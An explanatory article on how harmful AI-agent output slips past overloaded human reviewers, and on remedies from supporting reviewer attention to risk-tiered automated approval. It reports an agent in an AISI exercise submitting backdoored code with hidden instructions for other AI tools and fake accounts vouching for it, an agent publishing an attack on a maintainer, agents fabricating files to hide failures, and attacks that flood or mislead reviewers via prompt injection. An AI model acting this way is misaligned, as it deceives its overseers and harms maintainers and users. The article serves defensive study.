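# How overload lets harmful content past human reviewers of AI output, and how to detect it

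## How a harmful element gets past a person who reviews AI output

In human review of AI output, a person must agree before an AI system's work takes effect. Companies use it mainly with AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as running commands on a computer, changing software, sending messages or drafting documents. The reviewer is the person who must approve, reject or question the output, and the review gate is the point where nothing proceeds until she decides. The trade press usually calls this arrangement "human in the loop".

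A reviewer can stop only the harmful content she notices. She can miss a harmful element in plain view when she has many items to review, or when the items are very long or in a language she reads poorly. People who design review processes disagree about the remedy. Some want to support the reviewer's attention, while others want to send her far fewer items and let software decide the rest. Which approach is right depends a good deal on how harmful elements get through.

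### What the reviewer has in front of her

A developer might ask a coding agent to fix a failing test. Before the agent runs a command on her machine, it shows her the command and asks for permission. If she recognises the command, she decides in a second or two. She may answer fifty such prompts in an afternoon, nearly all of them for reading a file or rerunning the tests. But a one-line command can do several things at once, and what it does may depend on files that the prompt does not show.

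When the agent has finished, it submits its work as a pull request, a proposed code change that someone must approve before it is added to the shared code. Suppose the pull request changes 3,000 lines across 60 files. The reviewer reads the description, sees that the automated tests passed, carefully reads the files she knows and scrolls through the rest. Few of her colleagues would call that negligent, because reading every line carefully could take most of a working day and she has other work.

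In the third case, a purchasing manager receives a 90-page assessment of a supplier, which an AI system has compiled from contracts and letters. The analysis is in English, which she reads fluently, with long extracts in Polish, which she reads slowly. She reads the English summary and conclusions and checks the Polish pages only for names and figures. If a Polish clause contradicts the English summary, she won't notice by reading this way.

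### Load within one item and load across items

A single item can overload a reviewer by itself, as the supplier assessment does, through its length, density or language. Length is the simplest cause, because the reviewer runs out of time before she finishes reading. A dense item takes more working-out per line, so even a short one can overload her. A compact command may take longer to understand than five pages of meeting minutes. An unfamiliar language slows her down and also removes the small signals, such as an odd phrase or a wrong tone, that make a fluent reader stop. Studies of long and complex items have tried to measure the effect of each.

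Most permission prompts are easy, but there are too many of them. Overload across many items comes from volume, repetition and deadlines. In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, Tony Garcia, chief information and security officer at the financial technology company Infineo, says his coding agents can generate dozens of pull requests in a day, each of which needs human approval. He expects that a person will eventually approve a pile of them just to get them done. He estimates that "maybe 99%" of AI output is fine.

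Habituation and approval fatigue both affect a reviewer in that position. Habituation is a weakening response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. Approval fatigue is a decline in care after many similar requests for approval. To an observer, both look much like well-founded confidence in a good agent. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers is relevant to distinguishing them from such confidence.

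Garcia's rough figure also shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer's work. If 99% of items are fine, a reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 99 times in 100, but her catch rate, the share of harmful items that she stops, will be zero. A reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate, so we also need the false alarm rate, the share of harmless items that a reviewer or an automated check stops or flags.

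When harm is rare, even a modest false alarm rate can make most flags false alarms. Suppose an automated check screens 1,000 pull requests, 10 of which are harmful. It catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so it flags 8 harmful pull requests and about 50 harmless ones. About six out of seven flags the reviewer receives are false alarms, the kind of experience that produces habituation.

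Reducing one of the two sorts of load can increase the other. Splitting the 3,000-line pull request into twenty small ones makes each easier to read but gives the reviewer twenty decisions instead of one. Grouping fifty permission prompts into a single plan leaves only one decision, but the plan takes longer to read than any one prompt. A defender who treats "overload" as one quantity may therefore exchange one sort for the other without making the review any easier.

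Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, needs no overload at all. A reviewer with one short item and a free afternoon can still defer to it. Jason Bloomberg, an industry analyst, keeps the two apart in SiliconANGLE's *Why 'human in the loop' falls short* (2026): he lists automation bias as misplaced trust, and cognitive overload as the exhaustion of supervising high-volume systems that are rarely wrong. The difference matters for remedies, because cutting the queue in half gives the reviewer more time per item without giving her any reason to doubt the machine. (Researchers also use "cognitive overload" for attacks that push a language model past its own safety training, which is a different thing and involves no human reviewer.)

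### Buried, invisible and misdescribed content

If the pull request contains something harmful, the reviewer can miss it in several ways, and reading more carefully helps with some of them more than others.

A buried payload is a harmful element in plain view among so much harmless material that the reviewer will probably not read it. She could find it if she read that passage with enough knowledge and time, so paying more attention or reviewing a smaller item helps directly.

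A reviewer cannot find invisible content, however carefully she reads, because her screen shows something different from what the computer processes. She needs a tool that displays the underlying text, or an automated check that rejects anything a person cannot see. Content can also be hidden without any ill intent. Many code-review tools collapse large files by default, and a reviewer who never expands them approves lines she has not seen.

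Misdescribed content is visible and may be short, but its summary or label is false. For example, a reviewer reads "tidies up the settings" and approves a change that does something else. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of software risks, includes this in its ten leading risks for agent applications as "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". OWASP (2025) describes it as confident, polished explanations that misled human operators into approving harmful actions. Dashboards can mislead reviewers in a similar way without stating anything false. Bloomberg uses the term "interface compression" for a traffic-light display that hides the assumptions and dependencies of the underlying system.

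Misdescription makes it harder to reduce reviewers' workload, because the most natural way to do so is to give them a summary. The manager with the 90-page report would like a good English digest of the Polish extracts. If the same AI system writes both the report and the digest, an error or manipulation in one can easily recur in the other, and the digest she reads to save time is the less reliable of the two.

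### From outside text to the review gate

Some harmful elements are the agent's own mistakes. Others begin with prompt injection, in which an AI system reads material containing text that it wrongly treats as an instruction.

An agent constantly takes in outside text from web pages, emails, bug reports, a supplier's files and the output of other programs. The language model receives this text together with the user's request and cannot reliably tell instructions from data. If the outside text contains something that works as an instruction, the agent may follow it. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats to agents and defences against them, traces this weakness to the lack of separation between data and instructions.

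Prompt injection often changes only part of an agent's output. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker shifts an agent's plan by adding small goals, while the agent's reasoning still looks logical. The agent still does most of what the user asked for, and may do it well. Prompt injection therefore easily produces a buried payload, because the user's legitimate task supplies the harmless material around it and nobody has to add padding.

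If no automated check stops the result, it goes to a human reviewer, who is the last check. The reviewer sees the agent's output but seldom the text that altered it, and the output looks like any other from an agent whose last hundred were fine.

Harmful content can also get past a reviewer when it is not buried. In another of OWASP's scenarios, a prompt injection causes a business assistant to give the user the wrong bank details for a supplier, and she pays the attacker. The answer is short and simple, and she has only one payment to check, but she misses the error because she trusts the assistant and sees only its answer. She would catch it by comparing the account number with one she already holds. Reading the answer more slowly would not help, and a lighter workload would help only if she used the time to make that comparison.

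### What a partial reading catches

A hypothetical example puts numbers on the buried case. A reviewer has time to read 30% of a document. Of the faults that she actually reads, she recognises 80%. The document contains one fault, equally likely to be anywhere. Her chance of catching it is the chance that it lies in the part she reads, multiplied by the chance that she recognises it there:

0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24

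A reviewer who reads 30% of the pages and recognises 80% of the faults on them catches 24% of all faults and approves the other 76%. Even if she had enough expertise to recognise every fault she read, she would catch only 30%, because the rest would be on pages she never opened. If she instead read twice as many pages with her current expertise, she would catch 48%.

The calculation assumes that a fault is equally likely to be anywhere. The reviewer probably catches accidental faults more often than it predicts, because the 30% she chooses to check is where trouble usually starts. If 60% of accidental faults lie there, she catches 0.60 × 0.80, or 48%, of them for the same hours of work.

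Deliberate placement breaks the assumption in the other direction. An attacker who can guess the reading habits that help her catch accidental errors will put the harmful element in the parts she skips. If the chance that it is in the 30% she reads falls to one in twenty, her catch rate falls to 4%, even though her skill and effort have not changed. Even a good record of catching ordinary mistakes is therefore little evidence of how well she would do against an adversary.

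She could remove the attacker's advantage by choosing at random which 30% to read. The attacker could not predict her choice, so her catch rate would return to 24% wherever the element is, assuming that it sits in one place and that she can still recognise it out of context. But she would then skip pages she had good reason to suspect.

An adversary can also try again. If a reviewer catches 90% of harmful submissions, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are seldom independent, and the real chance is lower because a reviewer who has caught one attempt will look much harder at the next.

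### Accident and design

Harmful content can get past reviewers by accident or because an attacker planned it. OWASP's catalogue of seventeen threats covers the deliberate case in its entry "Overwhelming Human in the Loop". The entry describes attackers who exploit the limits of human attention with too many requests, artificial time pressure and complex decisions, until reviewers approve hastily. It also covers tampering with the interface to obscure critical information, and planting inconsistencies until reviewers no longer know what to trust. OWASP presents these as scenarios for planning defences and doesn't give their frequency, so the entry can't be used to estimate how much of what reviewers miss is deliberate.

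According to the same entry, the weakness arises wherever people cannot keep up with the work of many agents, even without an attacker. OWASP's recommended defences draw on both schools of thought about the remedy. They include ranking the review queue by risk, approving low-risk items automatically and capping notifications, but also spreading work among reviewers and giving them short AI-written explanations. This last recommendation is in tension with OWASP's own warning about polished explanations.

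Garcia said security chiefs should worry more about overwhelmed reviewers than manipulated ones. He said sophisticated attacks are real but probably do not affect ordinary organisations. This is one practitioner's judgement, based largely on his own team, and the 99% figure is a guess. Bloomberg's unranked list of a dozen flaws in human oversight has a similar balance. Only two involve a system that subverts or deceives its overseers, and the rest concern psychology, organisation and scale.

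Open-source software offers a case of overload with no attack behind it. Matplotlib, a plotting library for the Python programming language with about 130 million downloads a month, depends on volunteer maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. One of them writes in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that coding agents have brought a surge of low-quality contributions, which strains the maintainers' ability to keep up with reviews. Their answer was a rule that a human must stand behind any new code and show that he or she understands it. That moves some of the work back to the submitter. (The title refers to what followed when he closed one agent's proposal: the agent published an attack on his character.)

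Some harmful elements are inserted deliberately. In the xz Utils case of 2024, a contributor spent more than two years earning the trust of a compression library's maintainer, then inserted a backdoor, a concealed way into other people's computers. An engineer found it only because he looked into unusually slow logins. The clearest case with an AI agent comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the capabilities of advanced models.

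AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models in July 2026. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

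One attempt to backdoor an open-source project combined burial, invisibility and misdescription. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent submitted harmful code along with a working bug fix. The agent also included instructions for other people's AI tools that were invisible to people viewing the page, and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the change. The attempt lasted 34 hours and went through three versions of the harmful code, with each new version replacing one that somebody had challenged.

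In AISI's short account, a human maintainer caught the code. The fuller reports give much of the credit to a bystander. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a Reuters story, names him as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student who was looking for projects to contribute to. He posted a public warning and stood by it when two accounts replied, arguing in detail that he was wrong. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) also says an outside developer raised the alarm. A routine control on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, helped too. GitHub holds back automated checks on a newcomer's code until someone approves them, and nobody had.

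The case is weak evidence about overload, because no source indicates that the maintainer was struggling with a long queue, and a single refusal cannot show how often reviewers catch such attempts. It does show that an agent can try to deceive a reviewer without being told to, though under permissive conditions that do not apply to the public versions of these models. According to XenoSpectrum, later models did this far less in follow-up tests by Anthropic and AISI, but the two organisations disagree about whether the drop came from better training or from the models recognising that they were being tested.

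Counting known cases also can't show how often the cause is accidental rather than deliberate. An attack that somebody catches produces an incident report, but a tired reviewer's approval leaves the same log entry as a careful one. If the fault surfaces months later, people will probably file it as a bug. Accidental overload is therefore probably more common than the published cases suggest, which is consistent with Garcia's ranking but doesn't prove it.

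The two are also hard to separate in practice, because an attacker who buries something relies on a reviewer who already skims. AISI judged that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The maintainer in July had a stranger's public warning next to the code. A reviewer with dozens of pull requests that day and no warning would have had much less evidence of a problem.

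## The case for human review with support for the reviewer's attention

Some researchers accept that reviewers miss a great deal but still want a person to decide. They think companies build the review gate around what the agent produces and give little thought to what a person can read, remember and judge in an afternoon. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the fullest case for rebuilding it around the reviewer. Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Samir Passi works at the research institute Data & Society. They base their argument on earlier research and ran no experiment of their own.

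### Why a person has to decide

Mitchell and colleagues start from the harm an agent can do, such as deleting files, publishing private data or moving money, sometimes irreversibly. Developers can't rule this out by testing beforehand, because an agent chooses its own steps and nobody can list every sequence it might choose. Testing long sequences also takes far more resources than testing single answers. Checking the finished output misses some errors, so somebody or something has to judge the agent's actions while it is working.

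Software could do part of that judging. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, would let it do a good deal, but reserves three functions for people: deciding what the system is supposed to achieve, answering for the outcome, and halting everything if the automated checks may themselves have failed. In the supplier assessment, software could find that a Polish clause contradicts the English summary, but only the company can decide whether to accept the clause.

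Ghanem's argument supports keeping people in charge of the process, but it doesn't show that a person should approve every command. Mitchell and colleagues don't ask for that either. They would let agents act alone within set limits and save the reviewer's attention for decisions that need human judgement.

### How reviewing wears down the reviewer

Their argument centres on an idea Lisanne Bainbridge published in 1983 as the irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise the work and follow what is happening, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to step in.

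A developer who writes her own code knows which files depend on which. After six months of approving an agent's code, she has written less herself and understands less of the codebase. On most days this doesn't matter, but when the agent does something strange, she needs the knowledge she has stopped using. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer." In her case, it has meant losing some skill and some situation awareness, which is noticing and understanding the current state of a system.

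Mitchell and colleagues think current tools make matters worse. The reviewer is usually also the user, who wants the work finished. To follow an agent properly, she would have to keep its goal, plan and earlier actions in mind while the record grows faster than she can read it. People in that position take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both habits let through silent defects, which are errors that pass the visible checks and show up only on closer examination.

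The evidence cited for lasting decline is thinner. It consists of an observational study of endoscopists who had worked with AI, a study of brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, and complaints from a blog and an anonymous Reddit post. None of these tested the same reviewers of AI agents before and after months of approvals. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research closer to the mechanism. In that research, people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and when the guidance later turned out wrong, they were worse at detecting even obvious errors. The article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it's hard to say how much worse a reviewer of agents would get at catching errors.

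### From tired approvals to training

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how careless review might make later agents harder to review. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often evaluate agents by how many tasks the agents complete and how often users reject the results. If a tired reviewer approves a fluent plan without examining it, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training makes confident summaries, fewer interruptions and easily skimmed plans more common. The next reviewer then has less reason to stop and look, and approves even faster.

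Suppose an agent can present the same risky change either as a detailed account that lists the doubtful steps or as a smooth summary. An alert reviewer reads the change itself and approves it 70% of the time either way. A tired reviewer also approves 70% of the detailed accounts, because their warnings are hard to overlook, but approves 95% of the summaries. Training on the tired reviewer's approvals would favour the summary, even though the change is the same and nobody intended to hide anything.

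The paper describes this as a potential loop and reports no measurements of it in a deployed agent. It does have related findings: users prefer and trust models that agree with them more readily than other people would, and researchers have caught agents concealing a failure by fabricating a file or giving unsupported results. An agent that could predict what a reviewer won't inspect could hide a problem there.

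The loop's strength depends on how heavily developers train on approvals, which Mitchell and colleagues don't establish. They note that developers are replacing some human ratings with AI ratings, and take this as a reason to expect less correction from human feedback. But this replacement would also weaken their loop, because approvals by tired reviewers would have less influence on training.

### Remedies for developers and employers

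Developers and the organisations that use agents share responsibility for the proposed remedies. Developers decide what the reviewer sees and when, while the organisations set the reviewer's hours, targets and duties.

One remedy is for the reviewer to record her own judgement before she sees the agent's. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one meets, and it leaves a record that others can check later. Ghanem expresses the underlying problem in probabilities. Let *b* be the chance that the agent makes an error on a given item, and *t* the chance that the reviewer would miss an error there. Averaged over all items, the chance that an error gets through is

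P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E stands for the average. Cov, the covariance, is positive when the reviewer tends to miss errors on the same items where the agent tends to make them. Suppose the agent errs on 10% of items and the reviewer misses 20% of errors that come from elsewhere. If her misses were independent of the agent's errors, 2% of items would have an unnoticed error. If she misses 60% of the agent's own errors, because she read its answer first and adopted its reasoning, 6% of items will. Forming her own view first removes that source of dependence, but it doesn't help with items that both she and the agent find hard.

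No reviewer can write her own version of a 3,000-line pull request before reading it, but she could first list the files the fix should touch and then look closely at any other files it changes.

A second remedy is to ask the reviewer a question at the moment of approval, such as what assumption the approval rests on or what evidence would change their mind. Before a consequential action, the agent might have to wait for an explicit check, or offer several options instead of one to accept or refuse. Research on medical diagnosis suggests a limit to these measures. According to *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, a delay or a forced look at alternatives may reduce anchoring, but confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, often takes more demanding work, such as deliberately searching for evidence against that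 belief. A reviewer who already believes the agent is reliable may answer the question in its favour.

Reviewing in batches reduces interruptions. The agent completes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together, so the reviewer can see how they fit. A new setting may look harmless until she sees it next to the command that uses it. The unit has to stay small enough to read.

Breaks and shifts deal with fatigue directly. Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and doing it without. Working without AI also keeps their skills in use. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unassisted practice because an organisation could otherwise end up with nobody who understands the work well enough to check it.

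They would also separate the reviewer from anyone who gains from approval. A purchasing manager whose bonus depends on closing the contract shouldn't approve the supplier assessment. Employers also shouldn't reward reviewers for the number of items they clear. Separation is harder with coding agents, because the developer who wants the change is often the only person watching the agent. It then requires finding and paying a second person to review the work.

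The paper recommends combining several remedies, along with monitoring of review times and planted errors. Breaks, rotation and separation have the advantage of working even if the reviewer hasn't noticed that her attention is failing.

### Trials of cognitive forcing

Recording a judgement first and answering questions before approval are both examples of cognitive forcing, the use of design features that make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three forms of it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation at once, in some cases with a confidence figure. Before seeing the suggestion,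 others had to choose for themselves, wait 30 seconds, or click a button. The analysis covered 199 online workers.

| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: person chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: person followed its choice of ingredient | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| All questions: person made the best replacement | 17% | 35% | 33% |

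Wrong advice made people less likely to find the right ingredient, and forcing recovered a little under half of that loss. Over all questions, it brought little or no gain. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so the improvement there should have raised the overall share of right ingredients by nearly five percentage points. The share rose only from 56% to 57%, so forcing probably made people slightly worse when the AI was right. That may be acceptable at a review gate, where approving a harmful item is usually worse than querying a few good ones. Choosing first had no detectable advantage over waiting 30 seconds.

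Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also rated them lower on trust and liking, but the difference was statistically significant only among people who enjoy effortful thinking, who also benefited most. When the AI was wrong, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses its approval screen by user satisfaction could therefore reject the version that works best when the AI is wrong.

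Later trials have not clearly repeated the benefit. The trial closest to an agent's review gate is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and draft, and planted one error in each of three tasks. One group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

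In their summary, the researchers call the assumption questions the most effective at reducing overreliance. People who answered those questions accepted faulty output significantly less often than people who answered the what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, put the assumption group's odds of accurate feedback at less than half those of the group without questions. But compared with the unadjusted figures, it also reversed the ranking of all four groups and showed higher rather than lower accuracy on the faulty tasks. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards, in which case the adjusted result would favour the assumption questions. Until someone settles that, the trial is weak evidence either way.

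*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 150 people, in five groups of 30, planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to steer them. Without help, people followed the steering in 71.7% of decisions. A warning at the moment of steering cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the rate did not differ detectably from the rate without help. Groups of 30 are too small to reveal modest effects, so the written reply may have done some good. The paper also cites an earlier study in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias in AI-assisted decisions.

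Training in the same kind of thinking has also had mixed results in medicine. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who had the training made fewer diagnostic errors on written cases, and a study of medical students in which the training made no difference.

All these experiments were short, and no participant spent a whole working day approving things. A question that makes reviewers think the first time may be one they click through by the fiftieth. There is even less evidence for the other remedies. Mitchell and colleagues describe no trial of breaks, rotation, shifts or role separation with people who review AI agents. They cite vigilance research for breaks, a study of people supervising several unmanned vehicles for rotation, and the rest rules for airline crews for shifts. Their sources for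 batch review include an unsigned online handbook of coding practices. Fatigue probably affects reviewers in much the same way as it affects pilots, but nobody yet knows how many approvals a person can safely make before a break.

### What the law asks and what people can do

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring and lending. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, intervene, and override, reverse or disregard what the system produces. These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*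 (2026).

We have good reason to doubt that people can do all this. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and found that people mostly cannot perform the functions the policies prescribe. One of these functions is staying alert to automation bias. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, people who were generally harder to fool with misinformation flagged more of the chatbot's manipulative messages but were no less likely to follow its advice.

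Mitchell and colleagues cite Green to argue that appointing a reviewer achieves little unless somebody also makes competent review possible, though his finding could also be a reason to give up on human review. Spatola, who writes about American government agencies, gives some conditions for competent review. The reviewer needs a realistic amount of time and a power to override that she can actually use, and her employer should test whether she can still detect the system's failures after long exposure to it. He warns that oversight without such conditions becomes "procedural theater".

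The purchasing manager would need time to read the Polish extracts, or a colleague who reads Polish well, and the authority to delay the contract without a penalty. If the employer can't provide these, it will have a signed assessment that has received very little review.

### Will people adapt, or will better AI solve the problem?

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them, and that some improvements in reasoning have increased errors in how models use tools. Their point about the task seems stronger than their point about rapid change, which makes learning harder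 but not impossible. They also have no data that follow the same reviewers over time.

Another objection is that better tools, such as clearer explanations, fuller logs and visible reasoning, will be enough. Proponents of supporting reviewers' attention partly agree, and several of their own remedies are tools. But they argue that an explanation still needs a reader with the energy and knowledge to question it, and that it can itself be wrong or anchor the reader's judgement. No screen design makes up for six hours of continuous approvals or for a reviewer who doesn't know the subject. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis showing that explanations reduce overreliance under particular conditions, especially when checking the explanation takes less effort than doing the task unaided and the user has a real incentive to check. Toolmakers can aim for these conditions, but a long account of an agent's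 reasoning will often fail the first.

The last objection is that alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, will make review unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that people want conflicting things from the same system, so some failures will remain. They also doubt that training on user preferences can achieve it, because users tend to prefer fluent and agreeable output even when it makes them less careful. They would accept such training if developers checked the approvals against an independent measure of review quality.

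This last reply depends on how agents perform now, and it would weaken if developers could show, by some measure other than user approval, that serious errors had become very rare. Even then, Bainbridge's irony would apply. A reviewer who meets one serious error a year gets almost no practice at recognising them, so as the agent improves, she is needed less but also becomes worse at the reviewing that remains.

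## The case for sending people fewer items and letting software decide the rest

A developer who has approved forty harmless commands has less attention left for the next one. People who want to send reviewers far fewer items argue that every request uses up some of a reviewer's limited attention, including requests that never needed a person.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares two automated guards for the same coding agent, one that passes five actions a day to its reviewer and one that passes five hundred. The first is probably safer, even though a person checks fewer of the agent's actions, because its reviewer can read all five requests properly. The other reviewer is probably approving out of habit by the three-hundredth harmless action. Escalating a harmless item, which means passing it from an automated check to a person, therefore makes the reviewer more likely to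 miss the next dangerous one.

Fewer prompts should also reduce habituation, since a developer who sees only two a day has reason to think something unusual has happened.

Requiring developers to approve every command may also lead some of them to turn off the permission prompts altogether. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, used to ask for permission by default before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

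### Sorting requests by risk

The usual proposal is risk-tiered approval, in which an action's possible harm determines who must approve it. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes one version in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, part of its guidance for companies that build agents. In this version, an agent may read data without approval, and one reviewer approves low-risk changes. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, perhaps from several people or through a separate channel. If nobody answers in time, the system should usually block the action.

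The developer fixing a test would then see a prompt when the agent tries to delete a database, but not when it reads a file.

Sending people fewer requests works only if the software sorts requests by risk correctly. AWS warns against relying on a language model that reads the same outside text as the agent, because a prompt injection could get a dangerous request marked as low-risk. It recommends that fixed rules make the final decision, with a model as an optional adviser. Outside text can't change a fixed rule, but fixed rules are crude. They can distinguish deleting from reading, but not a deletion the user asked for from one the agent chose on its own.

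Research on learning to defer also considers whether the person would do any better than the software. The system learns which cases to decide itself and which to hand to an expert. Early methods mostly assumed that the expert's accuracy stays the same. Turan describes two later methods. DeCCaF limits how many cases each expert receives and gives more weight to more serious mistakes, while FALCON accounts for the expert's accuracy falling with fatigue. A system that took the purchasing manager's slow Polish into account would send a doubtful Polish clause to somebody else, however serious the clause was.

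### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode gives much of the sorting to a language model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead immediately, along with anything the user's own narrow rules allow. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because developers can inspect and reverse them later. A classifier model allows or blocks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

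The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the output of other programs and web pages, to keep out prompt injections. A separate check scans that output before the agent reads it and adds a warning if something looks like an injected instruction. But with so much removed, if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier lacks the information to determine whether the agent found the job in a list or made it up.

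More than twenty default rules describe what to block. They cover:

- destroying data or sending it outside the organisation;
- weakening security, for example by switching off logs;
- running untrusted code or searching for passwords to use;
- skipping review, or changing systems and jobs that other people depend on.

The classifier also has to decide whether the user authorised the action. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the code), and the agent prepares to delete a batch of them from the shared server. Auto mode should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.

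Each check starts with a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. If this flags an action, a slower second stage reasons through it. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. Adding the second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. Because the test included only 52 dangerous actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

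When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. If no user is present, it stops the process. The fallback gives a person control when a session has become unusual, but she may not have followed the work for hours and would need to read back through it before she could make an informed decision.

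Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. Enterprise customers and those who use Claude through other cloud services had to switch it on. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

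### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan, an independent researcher, tried to calculate how much a guard should escalate. He collected 125 agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Simple rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. The guard escalated every action scoring at or above a threshold and allowed the rest, so a lower threshold meant more work for the reviewer.

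He then assumed that the reviewer is perfect until she reaches her capacity and gets steadily worse after that:

r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

Here r is the reviewer's reliability, the chance that she stops a dangerous action. l is the number of items she has already reviewed, and C is her capacity. With C = 25, she catches everything up to item 25. At item 50 she is 25 past her capacity, so her reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 25, or 0.5. From item 65 onwards it stays at 0.2.

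Suppose a dangerous command reaches her as item 60, when her reliability is 0.3. If the guard had handled 20 of the earlier harmless items itself, the command would have been item 40, when her reliability is 0.7. Reviewing fewer items beforehand would more than double her chance of stopping it.

The guard will also allow some dangerous actions by mistake, and she gets no chance to stop those. But she would have caught only one in five of those that would have reached her after item 65, so little is lost there. The best escalation rate balances these two effects.

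| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 items | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 items | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer has a capacity of 25, escalating everything lets through about 47 of the 83 actions that Turan labelled as needing approval or blocking. Escalating 64% lets through about 35. Below 64% the total rises again, because the guard's mistakes outweigh what the reviewer gains from a shorter queue.

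Turan used the same curve to study what happens when somebody inflates the volume of harmless actions to wear the reviewer down. A strict guard that escalates 88% of routine actions would send her 44 of the first 50, well past her capacity, and she would then miss a dangerous action about 40% of the time. A guard that escalates 26% would send her 13 and leave her fully reliable. But after about 100 routine actions, the reviewer with the less strict guard also begins to tire, and by about 250 she is as unreliable as the one with the strict guard.

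The second guard's good result depends on the dangerous action still reaching the reviewer. A guard that escalates less is more likely to let that action run. The simulation shows how fewer escalations preserve the reviewer's attention, but it doesn't account for this added risk.

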